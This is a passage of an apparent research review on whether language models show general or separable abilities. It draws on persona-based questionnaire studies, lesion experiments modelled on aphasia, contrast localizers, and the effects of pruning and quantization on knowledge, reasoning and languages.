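Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) based the personas in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* on 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The researchers gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and prompted it to answer the others as that student would. The model answered each question in a separate call, and the researchers used its most probable answer, so there was no sampling noise. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

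The seven questionnaires contain 16 subscales. For each model, Hsu and colleagues calculated how the students' scores on one subscale correlated with the model's answers on another, and compared these correlations with those among the students. In the larger models the pattern was similar but exaggerated. For the instruction-trained Qwen with 14 billion parameters, the slope of the model's correlations against the students' was 1.53, so where two human correlations differed by 0.1, the model's differed by about 0.15 on average. The smallest models had slopes of about 0.5, so their correlations were weaker than the students'.

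Part of the exaggeration may come from the human data, because random error in people's answers weakens the correlations between their scores. When Hsu and colleagues corrected for this error in the human correlations between the seven whole questionnaires, the slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. But when they applied the correction to all 16 subscales, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92.

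They trust the first result more, because four of the subscales have only two questions each and very low estimated reliability, so the correction inflates the human figures. Leaving out every subscale with a reliability below 0.80 brought the slopes back to between 1.22 and 1.36, but left only five subscales. It is therefore uncertain how much the models exaggerate once we allow for noise in people's answers.

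Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, had found a similar pattern with larger models. They gave each model 816 people's answers to 20 personality questions and asked it to predict the same people's answers to nine other questionnaires. Gemini 2.5 reproduced the human pattern of correlations closely, with a slope of 1.42, and every model had a slope above 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models behave like ideal participants who answer without random error.

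There is also evidence that models link traits too neatly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about work and change with those of 37 models given personas based on the employees' profiles. On an index of similarity to the human data, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.81, a purely statistical method for generating artificial answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people the model imitated scored 0.89.

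A simulated employee's answers varied less from question to question than a real one's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. In an indirect effect, one trait affects another through a third. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested the models' answers for seven indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and found four of them.

### The model's structure or its picture of people

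Correlations across personas might come from the way a model's own abilities or tendencies vary, or from what it has learned about how traits go together in people. Similarly, if a novelist made all the anxious characters in a book lonely, this would tell us what the novelist thinks about anxious people, but not whether the novelist feels lonelier on anxious days.

For questionnaires, the evidence favours the second explanation. Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering and found that the models usually turned the 20 answers into a short description of the person's personality, then answered from that description. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the models did about as well when they received only the descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions contained the information needed to answer.

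Models also show a different structure when they answer as themselves. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models a Big Five personality questionnaire. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits, which are distinct in people, correlated at 0.92 or more and so were practically the same. A single model imitating many people can therefore come closer to the human structure than a large group of models answering as themselves. This comparison isn't decisive, since differences between models needn't have the same structure as differences within one model.

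In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, using both kinds of prompt. With a neutral prompt, one component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in scores between models. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far it gave socially desirable answers. This component resembles a general factor statistically, but it has nothing to do with ability.

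When models were prompted to answer as a typical human would, the variance between them on a typical question fell by about 61 percent. Under a third prompt, models were to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own workings came closest to the human experience in question, and the variance rose by about 20 percent. The models apparently agreed much more about people than about themselves, although asking for a typical person may also have encouraged middling answers. Three prompts are too few to show how answers vary together within one model.

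Averaging over questions made the results more repeatable. When a model was asked the same question twice with a neutral prompt, its answers matched 70.5 percent of the time. Across models, the two sets of single answers correlated at 0.55, while averages over 35 repeated questions correlated at 0.915.

Hsu and colleagues looked inside the model for its picture of people. For each subscale, they compared the model's internal activity when the prompt described someone with the highest possible scores to its activity when the prompt described someone with the lowest. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal numbers, and they checked whether traits that correlate in people had similar directions. In the largest instruction-trained model, the similarities between directions correlated with the human correlations at 0.66.

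No version without instruction training scored above 0.14 on this measure, yet some still exaggerated the human correlations in their answers. Hsu and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show that models use these directions to answer. Even if models did use them, the directions would represent relations between human traits, not a unified mechanism.

### Ability scores across prompts and personas

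On ability tests, which have right answers, telling a model to imitate a weak student often has little effect on its score, and scores that hardly vary can't show much covariance. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real Norwegian pupils averaged 69 percent on a reading test. Models told to answer as such pupils did far better, and the most capable ones approached 98 percent. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 99 percent whatever its persona.

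A persona that did lower the scores could be even more misleading. Suppose the prompt describes a pupil who is bad at mathematics. The model may have learned that such pupils often struggle with reading and science too, so it may deliberately make mistakes in all three subjects. Across many such personas, the scores would form a positive manifold, but the model would be copying the one Spearman found in people.

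*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tests personas with problems that have a tempting wrong answer and with questionnaires about personality and enjoyment of thinking. The researchers assign each persona a level of reflection and check whether the model preserves the intended differences and correlations. This is a good test of imitation, but any correlations the model preserved would be ones the researchers had put into the personas.

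Scores above those from a neutral prompt are better evidence about a model's ability than scores below them, because a model can give wrong answers to problems it can solve but can't fake solving a hard one.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, did find improvements. They changed the activity of neurons associated with high or low levels of each Big Five trait, instead of describing a person in the prompt, and tested the ten resulting conditions on six benchmarks. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every condition raised the average score for following instructions by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered the average score on BIG-Bench Hard by as much as 39.5 points.

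These opposite effects are evidence against the idea that each condition simply raises or lowers one general ability. However, they don't determine how the two scores correlate across the ten conditions, because the correlation depends only on differences between conditions. If every condition adds about 12 points to one test and subtracts about 20 from the other, those shared shifts don't affect the correlation.

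Some of those differences went in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found that models did better in the high-openness condition than in the low-openness one in about 90 percent of comparisons across models and benchmarks. The results for extraversion were similar. This is some evidence of a positive correlation between tasks, but the low-trait conditions may simply have disrupted the models more. The study has no table of correlations between benchmarks across conditions, and ten conditions would be very few to calculate them from.

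Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, come closest to such a table. They trained a model on one task, then trained 21 copies of it on a second task, each with a different wording of the same instruction. The wording barely affected performance on the second task, but in one case it changed performance on the first task by as much as 156 percent of the score with the original wording.

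They then tested the 21 copies on the first task and on eight tasks not used in training. Most correlations between these nine tasks were positive, often as high as 0.6, and a few were negative. With 21 copies, a correlation below about 0.43 could easily be due to chance, but a mostly positive pattern across many sets of tasks is harder to explain that way.

This looks like a positive manifold among near-identical versions of one model, probably because some wordings disrupted the model's existing knowledge less than others. Shi and colleagues found that training did the least harm when the model could already predict the right answers fairly well from the new wording. The amount of disruption could then raise or lower all the scores together, as scale does across models. But the experiment changed the models' parameters, so it doesn't show how a frozen model's scores vary from prompt to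 prompt.

No published study seems to have given one frozen model a broad set of ability tests, run every test under the same many conditions, and reported how the scores correlate. Such a study would need conditions that don't describe a person, such as the language of the instructions, the space allowed for working, or the amount of irrelevant text before each question. Researchers could then compare the factor loadings calculated across conditions with those calculated across models.

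The experiment would need several unrelated kinds of condition, because the effects of any one kind might be peculiar to it. If all of them produced loadings close to those between models, that would be evidence for the mechanism view. If each produced a different pattern, the frozen model would have no single structure across prompts to compare with the structure between models.

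## What lesions show about separate abilities

Prompts and personas change only a frozen model's input, while lesions change the model itself. Neuropsychologists have long used brain damage to work out which abilities are separate, but they must rely on whatever damage a stroke or injury has left.

### Association and dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it an association when the same damage harms two abilities, and a single dissociation when the damage harms ability A but spares ability B. A double dissociation also requires a second patient, or a second copy of a model, in which damage elsewhere harms B but spares A.

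An association is weak evidence that two abilities depend on the same part of the brain, because the damage may have affected two separate parts. *The low dimensionality of post-stroke cognitive deficits* (Sperber, Gallucci and Umarova, 2023) says that neuropsychologists traditionally gave associations less weight than dissociations.

A single dissociation can mislead too, because task B may simply be easier. Suppose a model uses one mechanism for an easy task and a hard one, and its success follows the Rasch formula. The easy task has a difficulty of 0, the hard task has a difficulty of 3, and the intact mechanism has an ability of 4:

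| Copy | Ability | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 98% | 73% |
| Mildly damaged | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Severely damaged | −2 | 12% | 1% |

Mild damage lowers the score on the hard task by 23 points and on the easy one by only 3. Someone who saw just these scores might conclude that the lesion had damaged a part that only the hard task uses.

Severe damage has the opposite effect. The easy task loses 86 points and the hard task 72, because the hard task's score was lower to begin with. If we compare only the drops, the two lesions look like a double dissociation, even though there is a single mechanism.

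Comparing the damaged copies with each other is safer. If both tasks rely on one mechanism, the copy in which it works better should do at least as well on both. Suppose another copy scored 60 percent on the easy task and 72 percent on the hard one. It would be worse than the mildly damaged copy at the easy task but better at the hard one, and no single ability could explain both results.

Two abilities can show a clear double dissociation and still share components. In the earlier example of four overlapping components, damaging component A harms programming and spares mathematics, while damaging component B does the reverse, yet both tasks also use components C and D. A double dissociation shows only that each task needs something the other does not, so the tasks could still share a bottleneck that neither lesion touched. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and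 colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1993 study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice in which graded damage to a small network without separate modules produced crossed deficits.

### Choosing a lesion and its controls

Researchers first choose which parts of a model to damage, such as attention heads, neurons, or units (single numbers in a layer's output). In a copy of the model, they can set those parts to zero, replace them with their average values, overwrite them with random weights, or add noise. Then they test the damaged copy on several abilities.

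The usual control is a random lesion of the same size. It shows whether the choice of parts mattered, or whether removing that many parts anywhere would have had the same effect. But lesions of equal size can do very unequal damage, so a stronger control also matches overall harm. Here is an invented example, in which a higher text-prediction error means that the model is worse at predicting ordinary text:

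| Copy | Neurons removed | Text-prediction error | Arithmetic | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 2.0 | 80% | 90% |
| Chosen neurons | 1% | 2.6 | 45% | 84% |
| Random, same size | 1% | 2.0 | 79% | 90% |
| Random, same damage | 12% | 2.6 | 62% | 70% |

The control of the same size shows that the chosen neurons matter more than most, but not that they matter for arithmetic in particular, because arithmetic might be the first ability to suffer from any serious damage. The last row rules out this explanation, because when both copies predict text equally badly, the one without the chosen neurons is worse at arithmetic but better at grammar.

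### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. This contrast has made aphasia a popular guide for lesion studies of language models.

Roll and colleagues made 2,528 lesions in five models of about 1 billion parameters. Each lesion zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one matrix of one layer. A layer has seven such matrices, four in its attention heads and three in its feedforward block of neurons. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms of aphasia. One copy with damaged attention described a scene by repeating "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over.

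At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of answers after feedforward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage, so the overall harm was similar. The mix of symptoms differed by more than chance would produce, but the difference was small. If we treat the 21 symptom rates as coordinates, the two kinds of damage lie 3.73 percentage points apart, or 8.05 points when the lesion removed a whole matrix.

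This isn't a double dissociation, because the eight largest differences were all in symptoms that feedforward damage made more common. Only two of these, unclear meaning and false starts, remained significant after correcting for the 21 symptoms tested. False starts are a fluency problem, yet Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as the kind that especially impairs fluency.

They also tried to match overall damage. In two of the models, they paired 96 feedforward lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that changed the model's predictions and final internal state by nearly the same amount. The symptom profiles in a typical pair were still 27 points apart. This counts against the idea that the two kinds of lesion differ only in severity. But with 20 prompts, a single answer changes a symptom's rate by 5 points, so some of that difference must be chance, and the profiles of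 two matched attention lesions would also differ somewhat.

The depth of the damaged layers made a clearer difference. Missing function words and oversimplified sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts peaked about 60 percent of the way through the model. This is closer to a crossed pattern, but a typical grammatical symptom appeared in only about 1 percent of answers. The models usually failed by repeating themselves (43 percent) or going off topic (39 percent).

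*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for lesions that cause a particular type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, along with garbled model output. They asked each of 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The search switched off each attention head in turn and ranked the heads by how much the answer then resembled the target type of aphasia. It then switched off the top heads together until the classifier identified the answer as that type, and restored any heads that didn't have to be off for that result.

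The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model and task overlapped heavily. A typical pair shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap across 13 pairs was three times what chance would produce. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

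The intended type of damage also did not carry over to new prompts. It appeared in only one of 184 answers, although general language damage was common. The lesioned models typically got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The lesions even lowered the probability of the correct answer on questions about history and world facts, typically by a factor of about 2.4.

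The new prompts were not the problem, because the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts when the researchers left the heads intact and instead added a fixed direction to the model's internal numbers. The search for lesions had tried many combinations of heads against a single answer, so it probably found some that worked for that answer by luck. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that restoring just one head usually lost the intended type, and that most of the resulting answers were garbled. If the lesions had disabled a separate "Broca part" or "Wernicke part" of the model, their effect should have been more robust.

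A lesion doesn't have to target a particular function to match patients closely, either. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added random noise to one layer at a time of a model that names pictures. They created 4,000 conditions by varying the layer, the amount of noise and the share of units affected. These included matches for the complete error profiles of 79.5 percent of 278 patients. Damaging only the units most involved in naming gave no better matches.

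In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which has 64 blocks in each layer and uses eight of them for each piece of text. They trained each model on transcripts of Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, identified the parts that changed most, and then damaged those parts, up to 2 percent of the model's total. These lesions lowered scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test more than random lesions of the same size did.

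In the ordinary model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions eventually lowered the score by similar amounts. In the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesion lowered it faster. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the mixture-of-experts model separates language functions more clearly. But the test combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into one score, so a faster fall might only mean that the Wernicke lesion was more severe. To show a dissociation, they would have to find that each lesion left a different part of the test intact.

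### A core shared by several languages

The best example of a selective pattern comes from Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They further trained six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on English, Chinese and French, and recorded which parameters mattered for all three languages and which mattered mainly for one. Then they set the top 1 percent of each group to zero.

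To measure the effect, the researchers used the models' internal activity to predict brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Lesions to the parameters for one language weakened these predictions most for native speakers of that language. This pattern extends a double dissociation to three languages, but the separation is a matter of degree. The English and French lesions weakened predictions for speakers of both languages more than for Chinese speakers.

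Damaging the shared core had a much larger effect, reducing the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32 percent on average. Random lesions did less harm. This looks at first like evidence for a unified mechanism.

But the core lesion almost destroyed the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that gives 100 possible next pieces of text equal probability has a perplexity of 100. In one version of Qwen2.5, the lesion raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the roughly 150,000 it would get by guessing evenly among all the pieces of text in its vocabulary. Such a model would fail any written test, however its other abilities were organised.

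Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest two remedies. Researchers could remove different percentages of the core to see how the effects grow, and they could compare the core lesion with other lesions that impair text prediction equally.

### Choosing parts with a localizer

Neuroscientists use a procedure called a functional localizer to find the language areas of a person's brain. They compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words. They selected the units that were most active for sentences relative to lists.

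In ten models, setting 0.125 percent of the units to zero clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. After a 1 percent lesion, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool" instead of giving the usual ending.

Localizers worked less well for other abilities. To find units for reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a contrast that neuroscientists use to find brain areas for demanding tasks. Removing the units it selected did specific damage to reasoning in only three of the ten models. A similar localizer for understanding other people's thoughts worked in only four.

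Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) reported even less encouraging results in a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find mathematics units, they compared hard sums with easy ones. To find social units, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They then removed the top 1 percent of units from each comparison.

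These lesions did no more harm to the matching benchmarks than random lesions did. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the supposed mathematics units. On all three social benchmarks, removing the mathematics units lowered scores more than removing the social units.

This may be a failure of the localizer, since it selects units by their activity rather than their effect on answers. A unit that responds to long numbers would be more active during hard sums even if it did nothing to solve them. The social localizer also used only ten stories of each kind. The results don't show that mathematics and social reasoning use the same parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on answers, and removing them lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on similar tasks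 but only 2.5 points on other kinds of task.

Localizers seem to work better for narrow abilities. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 points of English grammar. They used half of the sentences to choose the units and the other half to test the lesions, which guards against selecting units that only stood out by chance. Lesioning the chosen units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random lesions. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek 7B to 20.91 in Gemma 3 4B, so the method may not find equally important units in every model.

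Different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or a pronoun and its noun, shared 15 to 23 percent of their units with each other but only 6 to 8 percent with other points of grammar. The localizer found some fairly general units, including one in Gemma that was among the top 1 percent for 52 of the 67 points of grammar, but no unit in any model was among the top 1 percent for all 67.

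### Severity as a common cause

If researchers damage many copies of one model, test each copy on ten tasks and run a factor analysis, they are likely to find a general factor whether or not the model contains a general mechanism, unless they control the severity of the damage.

Stroke researchers have the same problem. In *A low-dimensional structure of neurological impairment in stroke*, three components accounted for about half of the variance in the deficits of 237 patients. The first component included problems with language, calculation and memory, which might suggest that these abilities depend on a common function.

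Sperber and colleagues tested how far the shape of the damage could explain such findings. Using brain images from 300 real stroke patients, they simulated deficits that each depended only on the lesion, not on one another. The simulated deficits still correlated, and principal component analysis suggested fewer separate functions than the researchers had simulated. In a stroke, a blocked artery damages everything it supplies, so neighbouring areas tend to be damaged together, and a large stroke damages more areas than a small one.

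The company with ten sealed modules can illustrate the effect of severity in a model. Suppose researchers remove 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the parameters in every module, using equal numbers of copies for each level. Every further 10 percent costs 10 points on each task, and independent noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores at the four levels lie 15 and 5 points above the average and 5 and 15 points below it, so severity contributes a variance of (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²)/4, or 125. The correlation between any two tasks is:

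*r = 125/(125 + 25) = 0.83*

The first component would account for 85 percent of the variance. The calculation is the same as for scale, with severity in place of compute. If every copy lost 20 percent of its parameters, the correlation would be zero. Compression changes a model more evenly than most lesions, but it can create a general factor in the same way when some copies are compressed more than others.

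Roll and colleagues compared lesions only within the same model, layer and percentage of weights removed. This controls for the size of the lesion but not for its effect, because one matrix may matter more than another.

Matching damage by its effect can hide a general mechanism. If researchers chose copies with the same average score on the ten tasks, they would push the average correlation below zero, as Krakauer did by removing the first component, even if such a mechanism were at work. Matching on a separate measure, such as text-prediction error, avoids this problem, but it could remove some of the effect the researchers are looking for if the mechanism also helps to predict text. Controlling for size can do the same when researchers compare different models.

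### Unfamiliar states and spare parts

A lesion can do harm for reasons unrelated to the damaged part's normal role. Suppose an attention head adds about 5 to the same internal number on every prompt, and later layers have adapted to that 5. The head's output carries no information about the prompt, but setting it to zero would give the later layers a value they never received in training, which might disrupt every task. Replacing the output with its average, about 5, would do almost no harm.

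Roll and colleagues found similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same when they replaced the activity of units with its average. These checks weaken the simplest version of the objection but don't rule it out, because an average value can still be unusual in combination with everything else the model is processing. Roll and colleagues therefore describe a lesion as a "controlled stress test" rather than a direct view of what a part normally does.

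A lesion can also understate a part's importance. A frozen model can't relearn a lost skill as a patient might, but it may already contain redundant parts. If either of two heads can perform the same step, removing one changes nothing, while removing both may severely impair the model. Someone who tested only single lesions would conclude that neither head mattered.

Backups seem to matter more in larger models. Roll and colleagues found no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed 25 percent of the weights from one feedforward matrix in several layers at once, 41 percent of the answers contained repetition loops. Comparable damage to an attention matrix caused loops in only 2 percent. A spared ability is therefore weaker evidence than a harmed one, because it may depend on the damaged part but have a backup. Every dissociation relies on a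 spared ability, so researchers should also damage parts together and check whether the ability survives.

### Telling language from reasoning

A lesion to basic language processing is likely to impair a model's performance in mathematics, law and programming, because the model can no longer read the questions or write the answers. Language processing would therefore be a bottleneck, but it would explain little of the general factor if most models were about equally good at it.

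AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of patients with damage confined to the brain's language areas. These patients had serious language problems, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's thoughts remained largely intact. Examiners can test such patients with pictures or gestures, but a text-only model can only respond in language, so it is hard to tell whether a lesion has damaged its reasoning or its ability to put that reasoning into words.

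Researchers could ask easy and hard questions in nearly the same words, such as short and long sums. If a damaged copy of a model still answered the easy questions in mathematics, law and programming but failed the hard ones, it could evidently still read. That would only be a single dissociation, though, and any damage may affect performance on hard questions first.

To separate language from reasoning, researchers would need a second lesion that left another copy of the model worse at grammar than the first copy but better at the hard questions. To connect the first lesion with the general factor, they would still have to check whether the drops it caused across many tasks followed the pattern of loadings calculated from different models. The studies of aphasia, grammar and brain activity did not measure enough different abilities to test this.

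## Which abilities pruning and quantization harm first

Developers often prune or quantize their models to make them cheaper to run, which damages the models. Pruning removes parts of a model, such as single weights, attention heads or whole layers. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, and reducing that to four bits leaves 16 possible values, while reducing it to two leaves four.

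Here is an invented neuron with three weights, which receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3:

| | Original | 4 bits (steps of 0.1) | 2 bits (steps of 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second weight | −0.57 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Third weight | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.56 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The sum is off by 0.04 with 4 bits and by 0.16 with 2 bits. Similar errors occur throughout the network. In return, storing Llama 3.1 8B in 4 bits cut its size from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes, as von Rad, Cao and Geiger report in *UniComp* (2026).

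Most compression affects the whole network, unlike a lesion, and engineers can increase it in measured steps, so researchers can see which abilities fail first. But engineers want to know how much memory they can save, so they rarely choose tests and methods that would distinguish one theory of ability from another.

### Facts first or reasoning first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured what share of a model's weights they could prune before it lost 5 percent of its original accuracy. The limit was 30 to 40 percent for questions about facts, and 50 to 60 percent when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models could lose 60 to 70 percent and still work out a rule for classifying sets of numbers from 32 examples in the prompt. This was also true for harder versions of the classification task, so the ability did not survive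 just because the task was easy.

Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more parameters, while a small set of reusable parameters might be enough for learning from examples. Such a set would be a fairly general mechanism, but they did not look for it inside the models.

Later studies seemed to find almost the opposite. Von Rad and colleagues reported that knowledge survived compression best and multi-step reasoning worst. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested models that reason at length before answering, and Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on very long inputs. The table gives changes in percentage points:

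| Source | Model | Compression | Facts | School maths | Competition maths | 14 languages | Long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Rad and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% pruned | −13.1 | −39.9 | −21.8 | −9.8 | – |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 bits | 0.0 | −5.2 | −10.4 | −6.7 | – |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% pruned | −5.1 | −11.8 | −32.4 | −5.8 | – |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 bits | −1.0 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −1.3 | – |
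| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 50% pruned | −6.6 | – | −42.3 | – | – |
| | R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 3 bits | −8.6 | – | −18.9 | – | – |
| Mekala and colleagues | Average of five models | 4 bits, three methods | −1.3 to −2.1 | – | – | – | −2.1 to −4.6 |

To test facts, the first four rows use MMLU, the next two use MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts), and the last uses biographies that the models wrote. In the long-input test, models must find a detail hidden in a long English text.

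### Answer options and distance from chance

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25 percent. After pruning, Llama's score fell from 61.4 to 48.3 percent, which is 79 percent of its original score but 64 percent of its original margin over guessing. Llama kept 48 percent of its score on the school mathematics problems, which aren't multiple choice. Correcting for guessing therefore halves the gap between the loss in knowledge and the loss in mathematics.

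A test can hide damage if the model scored near chance before compression. Llama started at 33.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, so its score could fall only about 8 points before reaching the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mekala and colleagues had the same problem with a test of reasoning about whole novels, on which models started at about 30 percent and chance was also 25 percent.

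In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of answer options by asking the same questions with and without them. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B. When the model had to produce the answer itself, it lost an average of 21% of the accuracy it could lose, compared with 5% when it only had to score four options.

When the pruned model failed to produce an answer but still picked it from the options, the answer's first token had typically fallen from first to third or fourth among the candidates. The right answer appeared at least once in ten sampled attempts for 57.0 percent of questions before pruning and 56.3 percent after. A drop in the ordinary score can therefore mean that the model has become less likely to give an answer, even though it still stores the fact.

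This helps explain why the later studies seem to contradict the 2023 study, which asked factual questions without offering answer options. Zhang and colleagues did the same and also found that factual recall could decline early. With 40 percent of its weights removed, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 13 to 6 percent on MuSiQue, but only from 63.3 to 56.7 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition.

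Answer options are not the whole explanation, however. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, also tested factual recall without answer options, and corrected all scores for guessing. In the Qwen3 family, using fewer bits harmed reasoning more than factual recall. According to their formula, if both abilities had a corrected score of 50 percent at 4 bits, reasoning would fall to about 39 percent at 3 bits and recall to about 42 percent. In the Llama 3 family, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

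### Languages other than English

The pruned model that Wen and colleagues tested lost 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili when it had to produce its own answers. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the Swahili gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points, which means much of the loss was recoverable.

Other results are less consistent. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that pruning disproportionately harms multilingual performance, but half of their multilingual score comes from a test of social bias. Pruned Llama kept only 64 percent of its score on that test. It kept 83 percent on the questions in 14 languages, slightly more than on the English MMLU. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantization did more harm on translated questions than on questions originally written in the language tested. Qwen 3.5 4B lost only 1 point on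 questions originally written in Swahili. The paper proposes that such losses come from damage to the route between other languages and an English-centred reasoning process, but scores alone can't confirm that such a route exists.

### How errors add up over steps

One mechanism can produce very different losses on short and long problems. Suppose a model solves every problem with the same mechanism, each step has the same chance of going wrong, and a single mistake spoils the answer. If *p* is the chance of getting one step right, then:

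*chance of a correct answer with k steps = p^k*

| Errors per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 95.1% | 77.8% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 81.7% | 36.4% |

If compression raises the error rate per step from 0.1 to 1 percent, the model's accuracy falls by 0.9 points on one-step problems and about 35 points on 50-step problems. Because the same increase in errors produces both drops, the larger drop on long problems doesn't necessarily mean that compression spared recall and damaged a separate reasoning ability.

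Llama's large drop in school mathematics, from 76.8 to 36.9 percent, could come from a much smaller drop in success per step. If each problem took five steps and every step had to be right, success per step would only have to fall from 95 to 82 percent. That is a smaller proportional loss than the one on MMLU after correcting for guessing. The order of loss therefore depends on whether we count whole answers or steps. This doesn't prove that facts suffered more, because real problems vary in length and models can catch their own mistakes.

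Losses grow with difficulty, as this account predicts. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found that the loss on MATH rose steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, where it could exceed 6 to 10 points. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that a 4-bit version of a 14-billion-parameter model matched the original overall but lost more than 2 points at the hardest level.

Long answers can also fail because the model never finishes them. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 points on school mathematics and 14.0 on AIME. The share of AIME answers that hit the length limit rose by 13.1 points, which may account for much of the loss. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines pruned models that reach the correct answer but then loop without committing to it, so the answer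 counts as wrong.

### Short answers that also suffer

The number of steps in an answer can't explain every loss. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time and gave the models sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only the first piece of text in the answer, so errors could not build up over written steps. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused a substantial drop in accuracy. Some of its failures on longer problems may therefore come from damage to its arithmetic.

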